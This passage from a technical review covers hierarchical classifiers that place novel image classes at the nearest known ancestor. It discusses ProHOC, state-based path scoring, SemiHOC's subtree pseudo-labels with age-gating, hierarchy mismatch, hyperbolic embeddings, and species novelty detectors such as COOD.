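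The okapi shows how this loss can happen. Its leaf probabilities are spread more evenly than the teapot's, with an entropy of 1.42, so "novel at the root" gets a probability of 0.59 and the classifier assigns the okapi to the root too. The leaf network's entropy measures uncertainty about the exact class, which can be as high for a new animal as for a teapot.

A score based on the animal-or-vehicle network would work better here. That network gives the okapi 0.95 for animal and 0.05 for vehicle, an entropy of only 0.20, so "novel at the root" gets 0.17 and the answer is animal again. If it gave the teapot 0.40 and 0.60, "novel at the root" would get 0.40 and neither branch would have more than half, so the teapot would still stop at the root. This variant would still need testing on real out-of-hierarchy images.

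### The threshold inside the formula

A year later, Wallin and colleagues described ProHOC as the only existing method for this task that doesn't require tuning a parameter to balance accuracy on known classes against accuracy on novel ones. This is a practical advantage, but the formula still fixes that balance in advance, and nobody has shown that it is the right balance for a given use.

The distance rule is a threshold of one half on a branch's probability. Combined with the entropy formula, it determines how much probability the leaf network must give its top leaf before the classifier predicts it. Suppose the coarse network gives animal a probability of 1, the leaf network gives vehicles none, and the other animals share the remainder evenly. The top leaf then needs a probability of about 0.77 if animal has two children, 0.81 if it has three and 0.90 if it has a hundred. A designer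 using a top-down method could set the same thresholds by hand.

For example, the first okapi in the softmax section had probabilities of 0.82 for zebra, 0.10 for lion, 0.05 for panda and 0.03 for the vehicles. At the animal node, ProHOC gives 0.37 to "novel animal" and 0.54 to zebra. Multiplying zebra's 0.54 by the 0.95 for animal gives 0.51 of the total, so the classifier calls this okapi a zebra. A lion at dusk with the same spread of probabilities would be correctly classified as a lion, just as narrowly.

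Anything that makes the networks more or less confident also shifts the balance between known and novel accuracy. Replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised novel accuracy on aircraft from 22.7% to 44.8% but lowered known accuracy from 78.0% to 55.6%. The average of the two barely changed, from 50.3% to 50.2%. The shift was an unintended result of the new features, which led to less specific answers.

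In their 2026 work, which uses ProHOC's predictions to label unlabelled images, Wallin and colleagues report that raising either the learning rate or dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) made the model less confident. This helped with novel classes and hurt known ones. They recommend the highest values that don't noticeably reduce accuracy on known classes. This method needs no novel examples, but it still tunes the balance between known and novel classes.

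A designer who wants a different balance between over-prediction and under-prediction could change their penalties in the distance rule. If each edge of over-prediction is penalized three times as much as an edge of under-prediction, the rule moves down to a branch only when that branch has more than three quarters of the probability. The designer can choose this ratio by judging how harmful each error is, without needing examples of the new sub-classes.

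This would work as intended only if ProHOC's probabilities matched how often it is right, and for novel classes they don't. When Wallin and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on iNaturalist19, more confident predictions were more often correct at leaves, but not at internal nodes. A probability of 0.59 for "novel animal" is therefore useful for choosing an answer, but it doesn't mean the animal has a 59% chance of being new. The formula also doesn't account for how common novelty is, so it gives the same 0.59 in a well-studied forest and in an unexplored one.

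### Scoring whole paths as states

Pyakurel and Yu also build one distribution over the tree, but they change how the network learns instead of adding a formula afterwards. Their 2025 method scores "states". A state is a combination of nodes that could apply to an input, and it is valid if those nodes form a path down from the root. For example, "animal and lion" is valid but "animal and truck" is not. The example tree has seven nodes below the root, which gives 128 possible combinations but only eight valid states: the root alone, animal alone, vehicle alone, and one for each leaf.

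According to Wallin and colleagues, the network outputs a logit for every node, combines the logits along each valid path, and turns the results into probabilities with a single softmax. Suppose that combining means adding, the root has a logit of 0, and an okapi produces these invented logits:

| animal | vehicle | panda | lion | zebra | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

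The state "animal" alone scores 3. Adding zebra lowers the score to 2.5, and adding panda or lion lowers it to 2. After the softmax, "animal" has a probability of 0.42, zebra 0.25, and panda and lion 0.15 each. The classifier labels the okapi only as "animal" because no known animal fits well enough to raise the score.

The more obvious way to train a hierarchical classifier is to maximise the path probability of the correct leaf. For a lion, the loss would be

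−log P(animal) − log P(lion | animal).

Pyakurel and Yu conclude from a theoretical analysis that this kind of training is sub-optimal. In their summary for general readers, they contrast methods that classify at each node independently with their own method, which learns from the relationships between parents and children, between more distant ancestors and descendants, and among siblings.

The loss above compares animal with vehicle, and lion with panda and zebra, but never lion with truck, so a photograph of a lion does not train the vehicle node. With one softmax over all the states, the same photograph instead raises the score of "animal and lion" relative to every other state, including "vehicle and truck".

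Pyakurel and Yu prove that the state-based representation guarantees maximising the probability on the path to the correct leaf. This applies only to inputs that have a correct leaf, such as lions. An okapi has none, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will stop at "animal", the right answer in that case. Training could even make that answer less likely, because if "animal" alone is one of the competing states, every photograph of a lion lowers that state's probability.

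Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works on novel classes. Pyakurel and Yu give the example of a model trained on fox sparrows and other known birds, which should label a Le Conte's sparrow as an unknown kind of sparrow. They report better results than earlier methods on several datasets with real hierarchies, and find that separate detectors at each node can perform poorly.

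The published comparisons don't show whether the state-based method or ProHOC's formula works better. Zhang and colleagues used the same set of detections to compare their own method of placing unknown objects in the hierarchy with ProHOC and three other methods, but they didn't test the state-based one. Their method was more accurate than all four.

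## Training on unlabelled data that contains novel classes

Most of the methods described so far train only on known classes, even though unlabelled photographs of new animals are often available. A wildlife camera, for example, takes far more pictures than anyone can label, and some of the unlabelled ones may show okapis. SemiHOC, which Wallin and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns from such a collection.

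The tree and the task stay the same, but the training data change. The classifier gets 10, 20 or 50 labelled photographs of each known class and a large unlabelled pool that mixes known and novel classes. On iNaturalist19, 20 labels per class give at most 14,420 labelled photographs, while the full training data contain about 157,000 photographs of known classes and 71,000 of novel ones. The method makes no assumption about how many novel photographs the pool contains for each internal node, so some nodes may have many and others none.

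### Why ordinary pseudo-labels fail

The usual way to learn from unlabelled images is pseudo-labelling. A model trained on the labelled images predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and its confident predictions then serve as true labels in further training. FixMatch, a widely used version, keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold.

Pseudo-labelling works if confident predictions are usually right, but they may not be when the unlabelled pool contains novel classes. If the leaf network gives a photograph of an okapi a probability of 0.96 for zebra, pseudo-labelling adds the photograph to the training data as a zebra. Training on it then increases the network's confidence when it misclassifies okapis as zebras.

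In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Taxonomic Labels*, Su and Maji (2021) measured how much novel classes reduce accuracy on known classes. They trained FixMatch to recognize 810 species, using extra images labelled only by phylum, a very broad biological group. Adding images of 1,629 other species lowered its accuracy on the known species from 47.9% to 41.1%. Every added image had a correct phylum label, but FixMatch could still assign it a wrong species.

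Novel classes in the unlabelled data don't always reduce accuracy on known classes. *Robust Learning with Limited Labels* (Wallin, 2026) reports experiments on other datasets in which FixMatch classified known classes better than all the methods designed for unlabelled data that mixes known and novel classes. However, it detected the novel classes poorly, and detection matters more here.

ProHOC can answer "novel animal", but its confident answers don't solve the problem because, as noted earlier, its confidence indicates accuracy only at leaves, not at internal nodes. A likely reason is that the probability of "novel animal" rises with the leaf network's uncertainty, and a blurred lion can cause as much uncertainty as an okapi.

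However, the errors that Wallin and colleagues found on iNaturalist19 followed a useful pattern. Of the images that ProHOC assigned to an internal node, 59.2% belonged at that node or somewhere below it. In 39.9% of cases, the model had chosen the parent of the correct node, such as "animal" for a lion. The exact node was therefore correct at most 19.3% of the time, but the image belonged at or below the chosen node about three times as often.

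### Labels that cover a whole branch

SemiHOC uses this weaker claim as its label. A subtree pseudo-label for a node means that the image belongs at that node or anywhere beneath it. An image x gets the label for node c if

Σ P(c′ | x) > 0.95,

where c′ runs over c and all its descendants, and the probabilities come from ProHOC's distribution over the whole tree. Unlike the probability of a single internal node, this sum is a good guide to accuracy. These invented outputs show how the rule works:

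| Photograph | panda | lion | zebra | novel animal | Total under animal | Labels below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear lion | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | animal, lion |
| blurred lion | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.97 | animal |
| okapi | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 | animal |
| teapot | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |

The blurred lion and the okapi get the same label, which is correct for both, so the method doesn't have to identify which one is from a new class. *Self-Supervised Learning from Semantically Imprecise Data* (2021) had already proposed placing pseudo-labels at internal nodes, where confusion is less likely.

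ProHOC has a separate network for each depth, and a subtree label trains only the networks down to the depth of its node. The okapi's label, "animal", trains the animal-or-vehicle network but not the leaf network. A pseudo-label of "novel animal" would train the leaf network to divide its probability evenly among panda, lion and zebra, which would be a mistake if the photograph showed a blurred lion.

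This caution also limits what the networks can learn from the pool. Okapis in the pool train the coarse network to recognise a wider range of animals, but they never train the leaf network to give uncertain predictions for them. A correctly labelled teapot trains no network, because its label is the root, which contains everything.

### Closing a node to late arrivals

Subtree labels alone don't prevent the model from labelling the okapi as a zebra. The model grows more confident as training continues, and the probability it assigns to zebra may eventually pass 0.95. Wallin and colleagues saw this across the unlabelled pool, with novel images getting labels deeper and deeper in the tree.

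They recorded when each image first received a label at each node. Most correct labels came early, while wrong ones tended to come in a separate, later group, mostly on similar-looking images that belonged higher in the tree. At the zebra leaf, for example, images of zebras would receive the label first and images of okapis later.

Age-gating uses this delay. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the unlabelled data), the method counts the new labels at every node. It closes a node to new labels once the count falls below 1% of its first peak. If new labels at the zebra leaf first peaked at 400, the leaf would close after an epoch with fewer than four. An okapi image that passes 0.95 for zebra after that keeps its "animal" label but doesn't get the "zebra" one. Images labelled "zebra" before the leaf closed keep that label as long as the model continues to assign it.

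Some late labels are correct, so the gate also excludes some real zebras, such as those photographed from an odd angle. On iNaturalist19 with 10 labels per class, a wide range of settings let through about 80% of all labels but only about 10% of the wrong ones. Looser settings quickly let through many more wrong labels.

With 20 labels per class and no gate, the final SemiHOC classifier placed most novel test images too deep in the hierarchy, often at a child of the correct node. Adding the gate made the correct node the most common prediction, and the remaining errors were split about evenly between too deep and too shallow. The gate hardly changed the results for known images.

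### The training loop

SemiHOC trains two copies of the depth networks, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. Both use image features from a frozen DINOv2 network. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student trains on 128 labelled images, with each label converted to the right level for each depth network.
2. The teacher predicts a distribution over the tree for 512 unlabelled images, and the method converts it into subtree labels.
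3. Age-gating removes labels that arrived after their node closed.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels while dropout hides a random 30% of its input and intermediate features.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.

The teacher averages many versions of the student, so its predictions are steadier. Dropout makes the student's task harder than the teacher's, because the student has to match the teacher's predictions using incomplete features. After 400 epochs, the teacher becomes the final classifier.

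### Results on three datasets

iNaturalist21-Aves, the third dataset alongside iNaturalist19 and SimpleHierImageNet, has 839 known and 647 novel bird species. The table shows the balanced mean hierarchical distance for novel classes, so lower is better. "Each depth separately" means every depth network makes its own pseudo-labels, as in FixMatch. "Single nodes" means ordinary pseudo-labels from ProHOC's predictions. The rows marked "all" use every known-class label and no unlabelled pool.

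| Dataset | Labels per class | No pool | Each depth separately | Single nodes | SemiHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist19 | 10 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| | 20 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| | 50 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| | all | 0.71 | | | |
| iNaturalist21-Aves | 10 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| | 20 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| | 50 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| | all | 0.73 | | | |
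| SimpleHierImageNet | 10 | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| | 20 | 1.73 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| | 50 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| | all | 1.36 | | | |

SemiHOC had the smallest distance at every number of labels from 10 to 50. Pseudo-labelling each depth separately was worse than ignoring the unlabelled pool in all nine cases, as expected from the okapi example.

On SimpleHierImageNet, however, SemiHOC beat ordinary node labels by only 0.01 to 0.03. Nearly all of its gain there came from using the unlabelled pool, and little came from subtree labels and age-gating. Even with 50 labels per class, SemiHOC remained well behind the model trained on all the labels.

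With 10 labels per class, the distance for known classes changed by only 0.01 on each dataset, so almost all the benefit was for novel classes. Known classes improved clearly only on iNaturalist19 with 50 labels, where the distance fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

On iNaturalist19, with an equal mix of known and novel classes, SemiHOC reached a distance of 0.69 using 20 labels per class. This was slightly better than the 0.71 of the model trained with all the labels, which average more than 200 per class. But that model was trained without any photographs of novel classes, and its extra labels helped little, since a model with 50 labels per class and no unlabelled pool reached 0.72.

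The fully labelled model might also have done better with other training settings, because all the methods shared the same settings on each dataset. On SimpleHierImageNet it scored 1.05 for the equal mix, whereas ProHOC had reached 0.86 a year earlier with DINOv2 features and all the labels. The two tests differ, though, because the newer one includes most photographs of the hidden classes in the training pool.

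Wallin and colleagues also trained a model with correct subtree labels for the whole pool. This model's distance for novel classes was 0.37 on iNaturalist19, 0.53 on the birds and 0.59 on SimpleHierImageNet. The pool therefore contains much more useful information than SemiHOC extracts, especially on the dataset where SemiHOC improved least on ordinary node labels.

### Novel classes that were not in the pool

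The novel classes in the test set are the same as those in the unlabelled pool, although the photographs differ. SemiHOC has therefore trained on unlabelled photographs of okapis before it has to place one. This setup suits a camera that stays in one forest, where most of the species in last year's photographs will appear again. The test does not measure how well the method would place a tapir if the pool contained none, and Wallin and colleagues leave that to future work.

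An earlier experiment without a hierarchy suggests that the difference could matter. In *ProSub*, Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024) divided the 200 classes of another image collection into 70 known classes, 70 novel classes that appeared in the unlabelled pool, and 60 that appeared nowhere in training. They measured how well three methods separated known from novel images.

| Method | AUROC, novel classes in the pool | AUROC, novel classes never seen |
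|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SeFOSS | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ProSub | 0.80 | 0.71 |

ProSub, which trains directly on the images it classifies as novel, lost most of its advantage on classes that were absent from its training data. Those classes were probably not harder, since the other two methods did at least as well on them as on the novel classes that were present. SemiHOC also trains on novel images, but only with broad labels such as "animal", which might help it recognise that a tapir is an animal even if it was trained on no tapirs. This could be tested by leaving some of the novel classes out of SemiHOC's training data too.

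*ProSub*'s result may not hold for every kind of novel training data. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained with artificial images of 90 kinds of object, 20 of which also appeared in its test sets. The researchers tested how well it performed on concepts missing from its training list. They attribute the overall drop in performance to the smaller variety of training objects, not to the loss of those particular concepts.

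### What still sets the balance

SemiHOC has no bias or stopping threshold to tune, but its learning rate and dropout serve a similar purpose. Wallin and colleagues chose the highest values that didn't noticeably harm performance on known classes. These were a dropout of 0.3 on all three datasets, and a learning rate of 0.01 on the two iNaturalist sets and 0.1 on SimpleHierImageNet.

The rule relies on a pattern in their iNaturalist19 results, where performance on known classes began to suffer at about the settings where performance on novel classes stopped improving much. Someone with a new dataset can measure performance only on the known classes, so they have to assume the pattern holds. Measuring that performance also requires labelled images, and with 10 per class, few can be set aside.

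The amount of novel training data can also shift the balance between accuracy on known and novel classes. In *SECOS* (2026), which sorts unlabelled images into known and novel classes without a hierarchy, using more pseudo-labelled novel images raised accuracy on novel classes and gradually lowered it on known ones. The street-scene detector was less sensitive to the amount. A quarter of its artificial outliers gave most of the improvement on unfamiliar objects, with almost no loss on known ones.

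### Other sources of novel examples

Some category discovery work also uses a hierarchy when the unlabelled data mixes known and new classes. *SEAL* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) uses a natural hierarchy to help separate these classes, and trains the predictions at different levels to agree. *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* includes a test that withholds classes from each group of siblings, and an adjustable fraction sets how many siblings keep their labels. If animal had four children and the fraction were one half, two would be known and two novel. The same design could show how SemiHOC's accuracy depends on the number of labelled siblings.

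When the pool has no novel photographs for a node, artificial examples are another option. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* generates outliers among a network's internal features that are meant to be neither too close to the known data nor obviously different from it. One intended use is detecting an unseen animal breed within a known broader class, which is the okapi's situation. To use such points in a hierarchy, a designer would also have to give each one a parent, for example by labelling a point generated near the lions and zebras "somewhere under animal".

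## When the hierarchy does not match what the model can see

All the methods described so far assume that new sub-classes share visible features with the known sub-classes of the same class, and that a network can learn these features from the known ones. For example, a classifier that has learned from pandas, lions and zebras can recognise an okapi as an animal because okapis also have legs, fur and eyes. Wallin and colleagues call this assumption a fundamental limitation of the task as they define it, because these methods cannot be expected to place a new class that shares no visible features with its siblings. Lee and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that classes close together in a hierarchy tend to look alike.

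Hierarchies often do not match visual similarity because people usually build them for other purposes. WordNet, for example, arranges words by meaning. In tieredImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a tree based on WordNet, analog and digital clocks are siblings under "timepiece", although one has hands and the other has digits. A laptop belongs under "portable computer" and a computer keyboard under "electronic equipment", nine edges away, although every laptop has a keyboard.

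A network can learn that both dials and glowing digits indicate a timepiece, but this won't help it recognise an hourglass as one. Laptops cause a different problem. Mistaking a laptop for a keyboard is an understandable visual error, but its hierarchical distance is nine, three times that of mistaking an okapi for a car.

### Good accuracy can hide a mismatch

A network can classify the known members of a broader class accurately even if the class isn't visually coherent. In the aircraft experiments of Wallin and colleagues, the top-level network identified the manufacturer of 94% of known aircraft. But when the correct answer for a novel aircraft was the manufacturer de Havilland, ProHOC's prediction was two edges off on average. The known de Havilland aircraft are small, while the novel one is a large passenger plane. The network can learn to recognise each small aircraft without learning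 anything that also applies to the large one.

The table shows the easiest and hardest correct answers for novel classes in each dataset, with the mean hierarchical distance.

| Dataset | Easiest | Distance | Hardest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | Boeing 737 | 0.53 | de Havilland | 2.02 |
| iNaturalist19 | *Enallagma* (damselflies) | 0.43 | *Lysimachia* (flowering plants) | 2.66 |
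| SimpleHierImageNet | oscine bird (songbirds) | 0.34 | game equipment | 4.22 |

Even a scientific taxonomy can group classes that look different, as the flowers in the genus *Lysimachia* differ greatly in colour and shape. Game equipment includes balls, which are round, but the photographs also show people and other objects. Visual similarity doesn't explain every result, since "cat" was the third-hardest answer on SimpleHierImageNet, at 3.23, although cats look much alike.

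Wallin and colleagues suggest that new songbird species are easy to detect because songbirds share a body shape, tail and beak, but species differ in colour and pattern. A classifier needs the shared features to find the parent class and the distinguishing features to recognise that the species is new.

Astronomers can have good reasons to separate a sub-type from its parent class even when the two look alike in brightness data, but a classifier given only that data can't tell that the sub-type is new. *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (2026) classifies short-lived events in the sky from measurements of their brightness. Leaving 114 peculiar sub-types out of the training data made no difference to the detection of 25 peculiar test events. The researchers attribute this to the sub-types' resemblance to their parent class in the brightness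 data.

### One child, two children, two parents

A class with only one known child can also cause problems. If the only known child of vehicle were car, the same photographs would train both classes. A softmax over a single child gives it a probability of 1 for every photograph, so the entropy and the divergence from an even split would both always be zero. A rule that stops at high entropy would therefore never stop at vehicle, while the top-down rule of Lee and colleagues, which continues only if the divergence is high, would always stop there.

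This is why Lee and colleagues merge such classes. On ImageNet, they also merged classes that covered exactly the same leaves, and the number of broader classes fell from 860 to 396. More than half of the broader classes therefore added no distinction that a model could learn from the training data. But merging also removes some possible answers. If vehicle and car become one class, the tree has no separate answer for a motorcycle.

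A network can be trained on a parent class with only two children, but they give it little evidence of what members of the class have in common. Wallin and colleagues give "duck" as an example from tieredImageNet. In the example tree, a network could learn to recognise vehicles by their wheels and the road beneath them, because cars and trucks have both, and then fail to recognise a boat as a vehicle. Methods that hide classes during training have even fewer children to learn from. NEST describes each group by its remaining members, so if it hid trucks, it would have only cars to describe vehicles.

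A class with two parents can cause a false report of novelty, as with the amphibious car whose probability was split between "land vehicle" and "boat". ProHOC can't represent such a class because its formula requires a tree in which every node has one parent. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) studies how classifiers learn broad and narrow classes. It uses both the full WordNet graph, which allows several parents, and a version simplified to a tree.

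Simplifying the graph to a tree avoids the split but can make the scoring unfair. If the tree keeps amphibious vehicles only under "land vehicle", a classifier that answers "boat" for a new amphibious bus is marked wrong, even though that answer is correct. Lee and colleagues avoided this by keeping the graph for ImageNet.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet tree

Wallin and colleagues rearranged tieredImageNet to create SimpleHierImageNet, using three criteria:

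- Siblings should share visual features.
- Classes that look similar should be only a few edges apart.
- Each internal node should have enough children for a network to learn their common features.

They removed internal nodes and moved parts of the tree, which reduced the internal nodes from 234 to 66. They also left out ten classes they found hard to place: website, face powder, shield, binder, lens cap, thimble, umbrella, guillotine, hourglass and sundial.

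This probably makes the benchmark easier than real use, for two reasons. First, the omitted classes are the kind that violate the visual-similarity assumption, but objects such as umbrellas will still appear in images from real homes and streets. Second, the tree was rearranged before the 80 hidden classes were chosen, so those classes had also been through a process meant to put them next to classes they resemble. Someone building a classifier can arrange only the known classes this way, and a new class may belong under a parent whose known members look nothing like it. The size of the effect is unknown because the experiments used only the rebuilt tree.

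The rebuilt benchmark is still difficult. ProHOC's mean distance for novel classes was larger on it than on the other two datasets, though the benchmark's tree is also much deeper. ProHOC's accuracy on novel classes, which doesn't depend on counting edges, was between its accuracies on the other two.

*Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* describes a similar clean-up of ImageNet, made for classifying known objects at several levels of detail. The researchers considered WordNet's hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, so they removed abstract nodes such as "entity" and "whole" and excluded branches with fewer than three levels. The resulting tree also covers fewer things, with 20 broad classes, 127 intermediate ones and 505 specific ones, down from 1,000 specific classes in the original.

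### Trees learned from data

Another option is to derive the tree from what a network has learned. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* compares three trees on the 100-class version of ImageNet. The first used only the direct WordNet parents of the leaves, and the second was a deeper WordNet tree without single-child nodes. The third was a binary tree built by clustering the classes by the weights of an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy on known classes and the AUROC for three novelty scores, all in percent.

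| Tree | Known accuracy | Path probability | Mean path entropy | Minimum path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, two levels | 82.2 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| WordNet, pruned | 82.4 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Binary, from weights | 81.3 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |

The trees differed by about one point at most, and the researchers saw no benefit from the visually derived one. The binary tree may have been at a disadvantage because each parent has only two children. The researchers still consider the choice of hierarchy critical and think it probably depends on the application.

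This comparison measured only whether the classifier could separate known from novel images, so it doesn't show which tree is best for finding the right parent. A learned tree's internal nodes also have no names, so someone has to decide what each node means before anyone can say where an okapi belongs.

More recent comparisons also show small differences between hierarchies, but they measure accuracy on known classes. *HCL-FF* (2026) trains a network layer by layer, using broad groups as the targets for early layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.0% with a WordNet tree, 70.8% with one derived from classifier weights, and 69.6% with one clustered from word vectors of the class names. The paper suggests that similarity in language doesn't always match similarity in appearance.

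Learned trees can be more balanced. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026), a paper on image compression, reports that cutting WordNet at a fixed depth gives groups of very unequal size, while clustering the class names by their representations in the image-and-text model CLIP gives balanced groups. Balance could help avoid parents with too few children, but the members of a group may still not look alike.

### Hyperbolic embeddings

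A hierarchy can also shape the space in which a network represents images. Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. Broad classes can therefore sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge. In a common version, the Poincaré ball, all points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre on an ordinary ruler, but the hyperbolic distance between points x and y is

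d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))).

Suppose lion and truck each lie at an ordinary distance of 0.9 from the centre, at right angles to each other. In hyperbolic distance, each is 2.94 from the centre and they are 5.20 apart. The direct route between them is 88% as long as the route through the centre, compared with 71% in ordinary space. Hyperbolic space is therefore closer to a tree, where the only route from lion to truck goes through the root.

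In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) first place every node of the tree in hyperbolic space so that the distance between two nodes matches the number of edges between them. They then fix these positions and train a network to put each image near the leaf for its class. Unfamiliar images tend to land between the known classes or closer to the centre.

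An uneven tree also causes problems. Kasarla and colleagues found that earlier methods pushed small branches towards the centre, where unfamiliar inputs also tend to land. They added a training term that keeps all nodes at the same level equally far from the centre.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the top softmax probability as the score, average AUROC rose from 77.1% for an ordinary network to 82.4%, but on near-OOD images from other datasets it rose only from 77.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test that hid half of the CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC on the hidden classes rose from 77.8% to 82.6%.

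Kasarla and colleagues also measured the distance from the predicted leaf to its common ancestor with the hidden class. This distance fell from 3.25 to 2.32. The figures are useful only for comparison with each other, since such a distance can't exceed 2 on CIFAR-100's standard two-level tree. The test shows that the network predicted a more closely related leaf, such as zebra instead of truck for an okapi, but not that it would stop at animal.

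Distance from the centre may also fail to separate a blurred photo of a lion from a photo of an okapi, since both can lie closer to the centre than a clear photo of a lion.

Training can also disturb the order from broad to specific. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, examine models that match images with captions. If p is a general caption and q a more specific image, ρ is distance from the centre and θ is the angle between them, their distance δ satisfies

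cosh δ = cosh(ρ_q − ρ_p) + sinh ρ_p · sinh ρ_q · (1 − cos θ).

Even when the angle between the two members of a matching pair is zero, they are still separated by the difference in their distances from the centre. Training that pulls matching pairs together therefore shrinks this difference, which is supposed to mark one member as more general. In one example, a photograph of an apple ended up closer to the centre than the word "apple".

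Luo and colleagues instead match images and captions by angle alone. A separate training term treats q as a kind of p only if ρ_q − ρ_p ≥ θ/β, with β fixed, so a larger angle requires a larger gap. Their model classified 41.5% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 37.6% for the next-best model. Its errors were also closer to the correct class in the WordNet hierarchy. These tests covered known categories, so they don't show whether the clearer ordering helps with new ones.

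### Language models and revised taxonomies

Language models can write a hierarchy when none exists. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT-4o for broader classes and then reviewing its suggestions by hand. Kasarla and colleagues mention the same option but leave checking such hierarchies to future work. These hierarchies may still not match how the classes look, because a language model could easily group analog and digital clocks together for the same reason that WordNet does.

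Language models can also find mistakes in existing hierarchies. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to look for errors in WordNet, then confirming them with Wikipedia. One error was that WordNet lists the indigo bunting as a finch, although it belongs to the cardinal family.

This correction changes which answer is right. Suppose the indigo bunting is a hidden class, the tree has known finches and known cardinals in sibling groups, and a model labels a photograph of an indigo bunting "finch". Under the old tree, that label is right. Under the corrected tree, the right answer is "cardinal", and "finch" is two edges away. If the corrected tree has no known cardinals, the right answer is the closest known ancestor, which is the parent of both groups. "Finch" is then one edge too specific. The correction may also make the task harder, because an indigo bunting has a short, thick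 bill like a finch's.

Overlapping classes can make a true answer count as an error. WordNet puts "tusker" directly under "mammal", separate from elephants, and *LLM Bottleneck* removed it because it overlaps with the elephant class. If a benchmark kept "tusker" as a hidden class, the expected answer for a photograph of an elephant with large tusks would be "mammal", and "elephant" would count as over-prediction.

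The "closest known ancestor" therefore depends on which tree is used, and which version of it. When biologists move a species to another family, old test labels need updating, and sometimes the classifier does too. A hierarchical softmax classifier needs retraining at the nodes whose children have changed, and ProHOC needs new training for the networks at the affected depths. A method such as Climbing, which adds up leaf probabilities, can keep its network and needs only new sums and a recalibrated threshold.

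## Use on species, driving, sensor and text data

A coarse answer is useful if someone can act on it. A museum can send an "unknown beetle" to its beetle specialist, and a car can respond differently to an "unknown animal" than to "unknown debris". Researchers have built systems for uses like these, but several only detect that something is new, without identifying its group.

### Species identification

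For *TerraIncognita*, a benchmark of insect photographs (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled rare and possibly undescribed species, typically only to the level of family. A classifier that answered "new species, owlet moth family" would therefore be about as specific as those experts.

*COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) combines 19 novelty measures into one score. Most are familiar, such as the top softmax probability and the distance to the nearest training images, but one uses the class hierarchy. It measures the distance in the tree between the species the network predicts and the species chosen by a vote among the 30 nearest training images. If the network labels an okapi "zebra" but most of the nearest training images show pandas, the disagreement is a sign of novelty. The supplement to *COOD* gives edges near the root more weight, so a disagreement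 between a bird and a plant counts much more than one between two gulls.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns the 19 measures into a score between 0 and 1. Training it requires labelled examples of both known and novel images. Hogeweg and colleagues consider the need for novel examples a slight disadvantage, but point out that these examples also make it easier to set the threshold.

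Their most relevant test uses a classifier for 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway. The table gives the share of images that each score flags when the threshold is set to flag 1% of correctly identified known images.

| Images | COOD | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 66% | 29% |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 91% | 58% |
| Pictures without organisms | 95% | 55% |
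| Known species, confidently mistaken for a distant one | 15% | 8% |
| Known species, other mistakes | 36% | 35% |

COOD caught more than twice as many foreign vertebrates as the softmax score did, but the test used only 230 photographs. COOD's forest had also trained on about 900 other photographs of foreign vertebrates from the same collection. Lee and Kang found that detectors trained this way do worse on novelty from a different source, so COOD's detection rate is likely to be lower with other cameras or in other regions.

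The 1% rate leaves out images of known species that the classifier misidentified. With these included, COOD flagged 4.3% of all images of known species. Many of those flags are useful, because the classifier named the wrong species, but they don't indicate new species. If one photograph in a hundred showed a new vertebrate species, only about 13% of the flags would mark new species.

COOD doesn't identify the group a new species belongs to. The identification system it was built for could supply a very broad group, because its first model sorts photographs into eight groups, such as plants, fungi and vertebrates, with 93.7% accuracy. Hogeweg and colleagues did not test this combination, but they trained a version of the forest that separates novel inputs from misidentified known ones. An app could use this version to request a better photograph in some cases and alert an expert in others.

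CUBE, the insect detector with a mean AUROC of 98.4%, also needs examples of species outside the known set. Tan and colleagues give each known species c a second logit e_c, called an exit, next to its ordinary logit z_c. The probability that an image resembling species c actually shows something new is

exp(e_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(e_c)).

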